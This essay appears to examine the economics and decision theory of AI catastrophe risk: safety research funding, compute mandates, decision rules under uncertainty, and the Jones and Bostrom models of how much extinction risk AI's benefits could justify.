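In slides from August 2025, Jones calls a smaller sum, $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. That is a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $280 per person. At $10 million per life, a year of this spending is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points. The baseline implies a reduction of only about 0.001 points, but it assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the hundredth. If the best projects get money first, $100 billion might well meet that threshold. The whole result depends on ξ, which nobody has measured.

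Jones's figure is not specifically a budget for research, either. The Covid "spending" was lost output, and his slides list slowing down and focusing on narrow AI among the possible ways to reduce the risk. The same calculation could be used to argue that a halt is worth the lost income.

### A minimum share of compute for safety

Some safety research needs a lot of compute, and companies have not always supplied it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise, and that executives declined the team's requests for compute, which kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

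A legal minimum would be harder to ignore. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum of 25 percent, an idea inspired by Evan Hubinger, and companies could meet part of it by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

A regulator would find it hard to decide what counts as safety research, because most projects probably mix safety and capability work and a company knows far more about its own projects than the regulator does. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety share. A company that used this share to improve its products would pay for all the compute and have to give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would mainly need to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

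Requiring publication could make the research less relevant. Useful safety experiments often need the code and algorithms behind a company's newest models, and the company won't want to use them if rivals can read the results. It might study older or simpler models instead. The group would therefore allow some exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to approve more redactions case by case, but they would have to publish any progress on capabilities.

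Because nobody has tried these rules, the minimum would start at around 5 percent, a tolerable amount even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the research seemed to produce safety without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to 25 percent. If publication failed, auditors could instead check privately that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the company's own models gained from it.

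Publication removes the reward for cheating, but a company could still meet its minimum with large, dull experiments that nobody needs. It might also try to count what it spends on running its products safely toward that minimum. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring may prevent more accidents than a published paper, but it is not research that anyone else can use, so a law would need to treat the two separately.

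### Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Safety research sometimes advances AI capabilities too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as alignment research and helped make chatbots a mass product. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

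How much this spillover matters depends on where the compute comes from. The AI Futures Project assumes that 25 points of safety research produce 5 points of capability work, or one for every five. Gan's lab has 50 percent of its compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety. Suppose the other 45 percent serves customers. At the assumed ratio, the safety research adds 1 point of capability work, so the lab's effective capability share is 51 percent. If the lab raises safety to 25 percent by taking compute from customers, the effective share rises to 55 percent. If it takes the compute from capability research, the share falls to 35 percent. At this ratio, the move gives capability work no net boost as long as at least a fifth of the moved compute comes from capability research.

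Publishing research increases the spillover because each company also benefits from its rivals' work. With three equal companies and no duplicated work, the 35 percent in the second case would become 45 percent. That is still below 51 percent, but most of the slowdown would be gone. The 5 percent is also only an assumption, and one discovery as useful as human feedback could make it far too low.

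### Are there enough projects and researchers?

Funding for safety research can grow faster than the number of people trained to use it. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* describes an argument by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a lack of talent limits the field more than a lack of money, because training takes time. Experienced mentors and leaders may be the scarcest. The overview also includes the reply that a shortage of researchers can itself result from too few paid training places.

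Recent growth supports the reply, at least for moderate sums. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and said the money would allow it to expand significantly (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). The companies also employ many capable people who don't work on safety. Mathur reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees out of reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) before its latest transfer of more than 100 staff. However, an engineer who is good at closing security holes may have no useful ideas about aligning a superintelligence, so transferring 100 people is not equivalent to adding 100 alignment researchers.

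None of this would let the field absorb 1 percent of American GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year and roughly 170 times the philanthropy expected in 2026. Jones does not suggest how to spend it. DT Next proposes spending on salaries for top computer scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. Buying computing power could use up billions of dollars quickly, but researchers would still have to think of experiments worth running.

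### Does the race simply continue?

The most serious objection is that extra funding does not change companies' incentives. Jones, like Hashim, calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, and tells Gilson that each lab may also think itself safer than its rivals. A larger safety budget changes neither. A company might even become more willing to train a dangerous model because it would feel better prepared. And if superintelligence arrives before the research is finished, the funding will have produced only partial results.

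Supporters can reply that published safety methods help every lab, including those that would never have paid to develop them. Inexpensive methods also give a company less to lose by being cautious. And a halt or slowdown achieves little unless somebody does good safety research in the meantime, so the money is useful under those options too. These are good reasons to fund the research, but they don't show that funding it is enough. Redirection affects the race directly only when it takes compute or staff away from capability research, and a company that does this alone risks falling behind. A rule covering every American company would remove the risk of falling behind American rivals, but not foreign ones.

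### Grants, mandates and taxes

Public grants are the simplest tool, but so far they have been small. Four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, an international funding coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute, will each receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The US National Science Foundation announced a programme worth $20 million over 2023 and 2024, with a quarter of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. Grants can pay people who are free to criticise AI companies and support work that no company would profit from. But academics rarely have access to unreleased models or enough computing power to study them, and grants don't reduce the resources going to capability research.

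A mandate on companies reaches exactly those models and that compute, at little cost to the taxpayer, but the companies choose most of the projects. Donating compute to nonprofits would reduce this problem, particularly if a government paid the researchers who used it. The AI Futures Project thinks a trial minimum of 5 to 20 percent would bring the greatest direct benefit of the trials it proposes. Companies could begin one voluntarily.

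Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, to pay for safety research. The tax would make capability research slightly more expensive and fund researchers whom AI companies had not chosen. Governments could collect it without inspecting labs. However, a flat tax would also make a hospital's mammogram software more expensive, and a tax in one country would encourage companies to build data centres in another. Taxing only the largest users would spare the hospital. Taxing the chips those users rent abroad, as well as the ones they buy at home, would make the tax harder to avoid.

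## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Jones's estimates, like all expected-value calculations, require probabilities, in this case a probability of catastrophe. A government that doesn't trust any such probability can use a different decision rule, which is a procedure for ranking options by their possible outcomes, with or without probabilities. Several of these rules are defensible, but they can rank the same options differently, so two governments with the same information and the same view of how good each outcome would be could choose opposite policies on AI.

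### A worked example

Suppose the world is in one of three states and nobody knows which. Safety may be easy, so ordinary care keeps superintelligence under control. It may be hard, so developers need extra time and effort to achieve it. Or it may be out of reach for now, so anyone who builds superintelligence soon will almost certainly lose control of it. The scores below are invented and run from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for safe superintelligence as early as possible.

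| Option | Safety is easy | Safety is hard | Safety is out of reach for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Redirect | 98 | 40 | 3 |
| Pace | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Halt | 40 | 45 | 40 |

Halting scores about the same in every column because the world stays roughly as it is. The other three options do well if safety is easy to achieve and badly if it cannot be achieved.

Some choices can be made without a decision rule. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus that nobody should pick a dominated option, meaning one that another option equals or beats in every state and beats in at least one. None of the four options here is dominated, but proceeding comes close. It beats redirecting only if safety is easy, and then by 2 points. If redirecting had no downside and scored 100 in that column, proceeding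 would be dominated, and the choice would be among the other three.

Expected value is the oldest of the rules. At chances of 80, 15 and 5 percent for the three states, redirecting is worth 0.80 × 98 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 3 = 84.55. Four different guesses about the chances produce four different winners:

| Chance that safety is easy, hard, out of reach | Proceed | Redirect | Pace | Halt | Best option |
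|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 3%, 2% | 95.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 40.2 | Proceed |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 83.0 | 84.6 | 81.5 | 40.8 | Redirect |
| One third each | 40.0 | 47.0 | 53.3 | 41.7 | Pace |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 12.0 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 40.5 | Halt |

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of using such guesses. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of consistency acts as if maximising expected value with some personal set of probabilities. But the proof doesn't show that those probabilities are any good, and all four guesses above are consistent.

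The result of giving every state an equal chance depends on how the states are divided. Splitting "out of reach for now" into three states (ten years, fifty years and for ever) and giving all five states an equal chance raises the total chance that safety is out of reach from a third to 60 percent. Halting then beats pacing by 41 to 36. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, calls the equal-chances principle essentially arbitrary.

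A rough range for a probability is sometimes enough to choose an option. On these scores, halting is best whenever the chance that safety is out of reach exceeds 62.5 percent, however the remaining probability is split between safety being easy and being hard. If the chance is below a third, pacing always beats halting. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis when people can agree on limits for a probability but not on a figure. With AI they can't agree on useful limits either, since published estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from about zero to 99 percent.

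### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin rule ignores probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. It comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who treated a decision as something like a game against an opponent who is expected to bring about the worst outcome of whichever option is chosen. The worst scores in the example are 0 for proceeding, 3 for redirecting, 10 for pacing and 40 for halting, so maximin favours halting.

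No other entry in the table affects this result. Halting would still win even if proceeding scored a million when safety is easy. Economists have long objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose this way. Sunstein thinks the objection fails when nobody can assign any probabilities, because it depends on the chooser knowing that the bad outcome is unlikely. When people do know this, the objection works against maximin. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, an unqualified maximin rule still requires them to eliminate it, almost regardless of what they must give up.

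*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces the other main rule, minimax regret, to Wald in 1950 and Savage in 1951. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same state. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

| Option | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if out of reach | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
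| Redirect | 2 | 20 | 37 | 37 |
| Pace | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Halt | 60 | 15 | 0 | 60 |

Under minimax regret, pacing ranks first and halting last. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, whereas minimax regret also counts the 60 points of benefit a government gives up to avoid a danger that turns out not to exist. It therefore appeals to people who worry about both failing to prevent harm and giving up benefits unnecessarily.

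Minimax regret doesn't always favour a middle course. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied the rule to climate policy. It found the best emissions policy for each possible state of the world, calculated how badly each would do in the other states, and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret. As its title indicates, allowing for the uncertainty supported faster cuts.

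Minimax regret can also favour dividing people between the options. Suppose (with invented figures) that treatment A cures between 50 and 60 percent of patients and treatment B between 40 and 90 percent. Under maximin, everyone gets A. The largest possible regret is 40 points if everyone gets A and 20 if everyone gets B. Under Manski's formula, 40/(40 + 20), or two-thirds, of the patients get B, and the largest regret falls to about 13 points. A government can divide patients or research grants this way, but letting only two-thirds of the frontier companies build superintelligence would still expose the whole world to the risk, because one loss of control would affect everyone.

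More strangely, an option nobody wants can change the rule's result. If we add a fifth option, dismantling the AI industry and destroying its chips, which scores 10, 10 and 75, its largest regret is 90, so it loses badly. But its 75 is now the best available score if safety is out of reach. That raises pacing's largest regret to 65 and leaves halting's at 60, so halting now wins. A campaigner could therefore shift a government's choice by getting an extreme proposal onto the list.

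### Changing one score

The scores matter as much as the rule, and changing one of them can remove every result that favoured a halt. Suppose somebody secretly builds superintelligence despite the halt, so that halting's score if safety is out of reach falls from 40 to 5. Halting's worst case is then below pacing's 10, so maximin favours pacing. Even with an 80 percent chance that safety is out of reach, halting has an expected value of 12.5 and pacing 23.

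The opposite happens if a halt is short and loses only 20 points when safety is easy, and so scores 80 in that case. Its largest regret then falls to 20, and halting is the best option under minimax regret. It is also the best option by expected value with equal chances, by 55 to 53.3.

The scale of 0 to 100 also makes a catastrophe look fairly mild. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse might widen the gaps in the last column. If those gaps more than double, pacing's largest regret rises above 60 and halting also wins under minimax regret. The two rules therefore disagree only if the catastrophe is rated as fairly mild.

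People who argue about AI often use more than one decision rule without naming any. Scher and colleagues propose very low limits on training, which comes close to maximin. They also ask world leaders to weigh the likelihood and consequences of the risks and benefits for pauses of different lengths, which is much closer to expected value.

### Unknown odds and sets of probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known reason to doubt that sensible people always choose by expected value. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Given a second choice, they would rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

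No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black suggests that red is more likely than black. Yellow wins in both bets of the second pair, so preferring "black or yellow" suggests that black is more likely than red. Both preferred bets have known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately, and that their behaviour follows a rule even though it violates Savage's axioms.

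This dislike of unknown odds is called ambiguity aversion. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that accommodates it. A person keeps a set of probability estimates, calculates each option's expected value under every estimate, and judges the option by the lowest result. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to two-thirds. The lowest estimate for a bet on black is therefore 0, so red is better, with its known chance of one-third. The lowest estimate for "red or yellow" is one-third, so "black or yellow" is better, with its known chance of two-thirds.

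In the AI example, the result depends on which estimates people include in the set. If the set holds only the estimate that safety is 95 percent likely to be easy, the rule favours proceeding. If people then add the 80 percent estimate, the rule favours redirecting. Also including an estimate of equal chances changes the result to pacing, and including the estimate that safety is probably out of reach changes it to halting. A single pessimist can therefore decide the policy, provided everyone else agrees that the pessimist's estimate is reasonable enough to include.

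*Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) sets out how to combine regret with a set of probabilities. With all four guesses in the set, the largest shortfall in expected value is 17.5 points for pacing, 24.3 for redirecting, 28.5 for proceeding and 55.5 for halting. This approach therefore favours pacing, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule favours halting with the same four guesses.

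Ellsberg's evidence about what people prefer doesn't prove that governments should share the preference. Ambiguity aversion also doesn't necessarily favour a halt. Halting looks like the bet with known odds here only because the invented scores make it equally good in every state. The outcome of a real halt would depend on foreign governments, secret projects and how long the halt lasted, and nobody knows those odds either.

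### The precautionary principle

Most people who want caution under uncertainty appeal to the precautionary principle rather than to a formal rule. Its wording varies a lot. The Rio Declaration of 1992 said only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect.

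*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that the precautionary principle has spread in international law from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies, and uses it to argue that states have an obligation to regulate AI. Lawfare ties the principle directly to maximin and calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits it.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes the standard objection to the principle as a dilemma. A weak version is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, while a strong version is incoherent, because precautions can cause serious harm too. Sunstein developed the second objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005).

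If a plausible chance of serious harm is enough to forbid an option, the precautionary principle forbids all four options for AI development. Proceeding might end in extinction. A halt might leave people to die of diseases that AI could have cured, and enforcing it by bombing data centres might start a war. Pacing might let a less careful rival take the lead, and redirecting might make a dangerous model look safe enough to train.

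The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this result by limiting when maximin applies. His 2006 defence builds on conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Suppose option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Choosing B seems obviously right because there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the extra $50, and the worst outcome of A is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, and Hopster writes that all scholars of the principle seem to agree on this. Steel's summary of Gardiner's conditions also includes the condition that the precaution must be certain to prevent the catastrophe.

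AI meets some of these conditions. Its worst outcome is plainly unacceptable, and there are no reliable probabilities. The threat is hard to call far-fetched when researchers' median estimate of its probability is 5 percent, though LeCun would deny that it is realistic.

The argument fails mainly on the condition about gains. Patients waiting for treatments do not "care little" about what advanced AI might do for them, and Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. A short halt that exempted medical AI would come closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban. But a shorter halt is also less certain to prevent a catastrophe, which makes the other condition harder to meet.

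Steel thinks Gardiner avoids incoherence only by limiting the principle to easy cases, where several other decision rules would recommend the same thing. His own answer to the dilemma is that the precaution should match the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring, among the precautions that pass that test, those with smaller drawbacks.

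For AI, consistency depends on how bad a harm must be before the principle applies. The version "if an activity has a realistic chance of causing human extinction, stop it" forbids proceeding, and it permits a halt unless the halt itself has a realistic chance of causing extinction. If "human extinction" is replaced with "a million deaths", the principle may forbid a halt too, because delaying cures could cause that many deaths. Supporters of a halt can therefore answer Sunstein, but only with a principle specifically about extinction or something comparable. To satisfy efficiency, they must also show that pacing or redirecting development would not be enough.

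Sunstein is more sympathetic to precaution than his reputation suggests. He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much a government loses by guarding against it. Both questions can be answered roughly without probabilities. He also points out that a society facing 20 possible catastrophes could ruin itself by spending whatever it took to remove the first. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable where the possible catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many precautions. He includes AI among his examples.

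### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value is also hard to apply to catastrophes. Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that leaving out a catastrophe, such as runaway AI, because nobody can quantify its probability may seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis. Including it can skew the analysis just as badly.

Suppose that each time the size of a possible loss doubles, its probability halves. A loss of 1 has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 has a probability of 1/4, a loss of 4 has a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell to a quarter at each doubling, each term would be half the one before and the total would be finite. Whether the expected loss is finite therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities of extreme losses shrink, and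 data is scarcest for those losses.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. When evidence is limited, the probability of damage falls only slowly as the damage gets more extreme. In a standard model of welfare, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. If that value rises fast enough compared with the falling probability, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. This implies that society should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little more later.

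Few people accept this as practical advice, and critics such as the economist William Nordhaus replied that it depends on special assumptions. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to cap the loss. Jones's figure of $10 million per life does this for AI, because the total for a finite number of people is then finite. But the recommendation then depends on the cap, which is a value judgement. The problem is worse if the possible benefits of AI are also unlimited, because the sum of an infinite loss and an infinite gain is undefined.

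Philosophers call a related problem fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if a large enough prize can always outweigh a guaranteed benefit, no matter how small the chance of winning. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> people. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion then saves a million lives in expectation. It therefore has a higher expected value than a project that would certainly save 900,000 people today, even though hardly anyone could tell whether the first project had done anything.

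This reasoning doesn't reliably favour caution. Someone else can imagine a one-in-ten-billion chance that a halt permanently prevents a marvellous future and give it the same enormous weight, so the choice of policy depends on which improbable story a person happens to think of.

One remedy is to ignore chances below some threshold, but this lets people dismiss a large risk by dividing it into small ones. If each training run has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a government might ignore every run, yet 100,000 runs carry a combined risk of about 9.5 percent. Another remedy is to limit how much any outcome can count, but then beyond some point a billion additional deaths hardly matter. Both remedies have defenders despite these problems.

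Most of the case for limiting AI doesn't need fanatical reasoning, because even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is far larger than the chances that make fanaticism a problem. Fanaticism is a good objection to the claim that any chance of extinction, however tiny, justifies a halt, but a weak one to someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent.

### Options that do tolerably well

Robust decision making is a way to choose policies largely without searching for the right probabilities. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes it as a set of tools for making better decisions without making better predictions. Analysts build one or more computer models, run each policy through thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions that make it fail. They then change the policy to address those failures, or choose warning signs that would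 lead a government to switch policies, and run everything again.

*tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a proposal for using these methods in AI governance, explains the idea with the board game Othello. Predicting an opponent's most likely moves is useless once the opponent plays something else. A robust planner would test a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, in billions of simulated games. If the strategy often failed near the end, the planner would prepare a different one for the endgame.

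In the worked example, the best option depends on what counts as "tolerable". If the minimum tolerable score is 40, halting passes in all three states, redirecting and pacing each pass in two, and proceeding passes in one. If it is 50, pacing passes in two, proceeding and redirecting each pass in one, and halting passes in none. Analysts have avoided choosing a probability, but they still have to choose a standard. That may be progress, since citizens are better qualified to judge what they would tolerate than to estimate the chance of an AI takeover. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert wants experts, decision-makers and the public to work through such choices together.

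The main published application to AI policy concerns the economy. In the RAND report *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of scenarios. The model separates horizontal automation, which replaces human workers, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. The scenarios differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. Sytsma compared the packages by growth, inequality, regret and how often they reached a desired result. All of the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective.

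That is a useful demonstration of the method, but none of the outcomes was a catastrophe. The Othello example's author knew of nobody applying the method to AI governance.

Others apply the same idea without the simulations. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner recommend fiscal policies that would work under different economic scenarios, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) does the same for labour policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Participants at a meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) looked for "no-regrets" actions that the government could take now. Taken literally, that standard is demanding, since none of the four options in the example has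 zero regret in every state, though a cheap preparation such as Barnett and Scher's off switch might come close.

A full analysis of the four options would have to include models from both camps of experts, because a model that treats AI as a controllable tool cannot show what happens if AI is an uncontrollable agent, however many times it is run. Manski also notes that decision theory covers only the states somebody has thought to list. The three columns in the example omit, for instance, a world in which developers wrongly believe they have solved safety, and adding that column could change the ranking again.

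## How much risk the benefits could justify, and for whom

The worked example used invented scores, and changing one of them could change which option comes out best. The score for safe superintelligence is a judgement about how much its benefits are worth compared with extinction. An economist and a philosopher have each built a model of that comparison, one starting from income and the other from years of life. Both models count only extinction as a catastrophe and leave out a loss of control that people survive, so this section uses "catastrophe" in that narrower sense.

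### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but carries the same risk each year of killing everyone. A planner chooses how many years to run it before switching it off, after which people keep the income they have reached.

Call the growth rate *g*, the yearly risk δ and the number of years *T*. Consumption per person is *c*, the welfare it brings is *u*(*c*), and being dead counts as zero. The chance of surviving *T* years is e<sup>−δ*T*</sup>, and consumption by then has grown from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>. The planner therefore maximises

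e<sup>−δ*T*</sup> × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>)

Another year of AI brings a δ chance of losing everything, which costs δ × *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by *g* × *c*, and if one more dollar adds *u*′(*c*) of welfare, that is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). The planner should stop when the cost has caught up with the gain, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the planner should run it until a year of life is worth 30 times yearly consumption. The figure for the United States today is about 6, based on Jones's values of around $250,000 for a year of life and around $40,000 for yearly consumption per person. His examples use 10 percent growth and a risk of 1 or 2 percent a year, and he calls the risk figures completely made up.

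As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises towards the stopping point. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2, and today's consumption is set at 1, welfare equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Welfare is then 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth.

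| γ | Years of AI at 10% growth | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at 30% growth | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 80 | 55% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 5.0 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 2.6 | 2.5% |

The yearly risk is 1 percent throughout, and the 30 percent columns apply the same formula to faster growth. If γ is 1 and growth is 10 percent, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking to make everyone 55 times richer. If γ is 2, the tolerable risk falls to about 4 percent. Tripling the growth rate then hardly changes that figure, because the extra money does little for people who are already well off.

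The top row is hard to take seriously. At 30 percent growth, the planner would run AI until people consume 26 billion times as much as they do now, despite a better-than-even risk of killing everyone. This seems a better reason to doubt that γ is 1 than to accept the risk.

The yearly risk matters just as much. At 10 percent growth and 2 percent risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on for any γ in the table. The model also favors AI by assuming that the economy would not grow without it. If the economy instead grows by 2 percent a year without AI, the time the planner should run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in a nearly logarithmic case (γ of 1.01).

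### Longer lives reverse the result

An AI that could speed up growth this much would probably also improve medicine. A second model in the same paper allows for that. The planner now makes one choice, to adopt AI for good or never to adopt it, and adoption carries a single immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. These are the highest risks worth taking:

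| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespans doubled | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Once γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth raises the tolerable risk only slightly, while a second century of life multiplies it several times. Jones explains that extra years of life are measured in the same units as extinction risk, so their value isn't capped as the value of extra wealth is.

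Most of the effect comes from the lower death rate. The model discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and a death rate of 1 percent a year works like another 1 percent of discounting. An endless stream of good years is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 good years now. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. A person could therefore accept a 25 percent chance of losing all 67 and still break even with the original 50, even with no extra income.

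The AI researchers' median estimate was 5 percent. If γ is 2, that is almost exactly the most that fast growth alone could justify, and far less than the 29 percent that growth with doubled lifespans could justify. The case for accepting such a risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on income. But Jones assumes the doubled lifespans rather than deriving them from the model, so the 29 percent is only as reliable as a guess about what AI will do for medicine.

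### Launching now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life rather than income. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

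The simplest version has two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

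(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The 97 percent threshold shows only when a launch would lengthen the average life on these assumptions. Bostrom does not claim that a risk that high is acceptable, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his later models of how long to wait for safer systems, some delay is usually best when the risk is high. But he also writes in the paper's abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so it is understandable that some readers thought he was recommending haste.

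### What the 97 percent depends on

The threshold counts a year of life in the thirty-fifth century as fully as next year. Few people value their lives that way. Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, which is an even bet if all years count equally. He also considers people who simply care less about the distant future. His formulas, with his middle settings, give these thresholds for launching now rather than never:

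| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching is better |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with later years adding gradually less | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, with both adjustments | Just over a third |
| 1,400 years, with both adjustments and life twice as good | About 60% |
| 60 years, all counted equally | 33% |
| 60 years, discounted at 3% a year | 15% |

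Discounting makes the biggest difference by far. The gradual loss of value has little effect because its setting is mild. That setting comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value a ninth century of life.

The medical gains are uncertain as well. If a successful launch had only a 10 percent chance of bringing the 1,400 years, and otherwise left people with their 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, the average would be about 54 years, which would still justify a 25 percent risk of extinction. That is close to the fanaticism that makes expected value so awkward to use when the stakes are enormous.

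The average can stay the same even when access is unequal. If a tenth of the population gets 1,400 years and everyone else keeps 40, the average is again 176 and the threshold again 77 percent. But nine people in ten gain nothing from the launch, so any risk leaves them worse off. Bostrom assumes in his calculations that everyone gets the same medicine. He acknowledges that the country that gets there first, or the people who carry out the launch, might benefit more, but he leaves that out of his analysis.

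Death is also the worst outcome in the model. One critic argues that powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the tolerable chance of failure would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. But a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment is higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly reach 100 percent on his assumptions.

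People might live much longer even without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine gave them 400 more years, the threshold would be 71 percent, and they would lose far less by waiting for a safer launch. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably. A critic complains that he models eight scenarios for safety research but never estimates how likely such treatments are. Bostrom told another reader that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but that technical progress has been slow so far. Medicine could still advance if governments decided never to launch superintelligence, since the ban that Scher and colleagues drafted would let specialised AI for drug discovery continue.

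### Would people agree to the operation?

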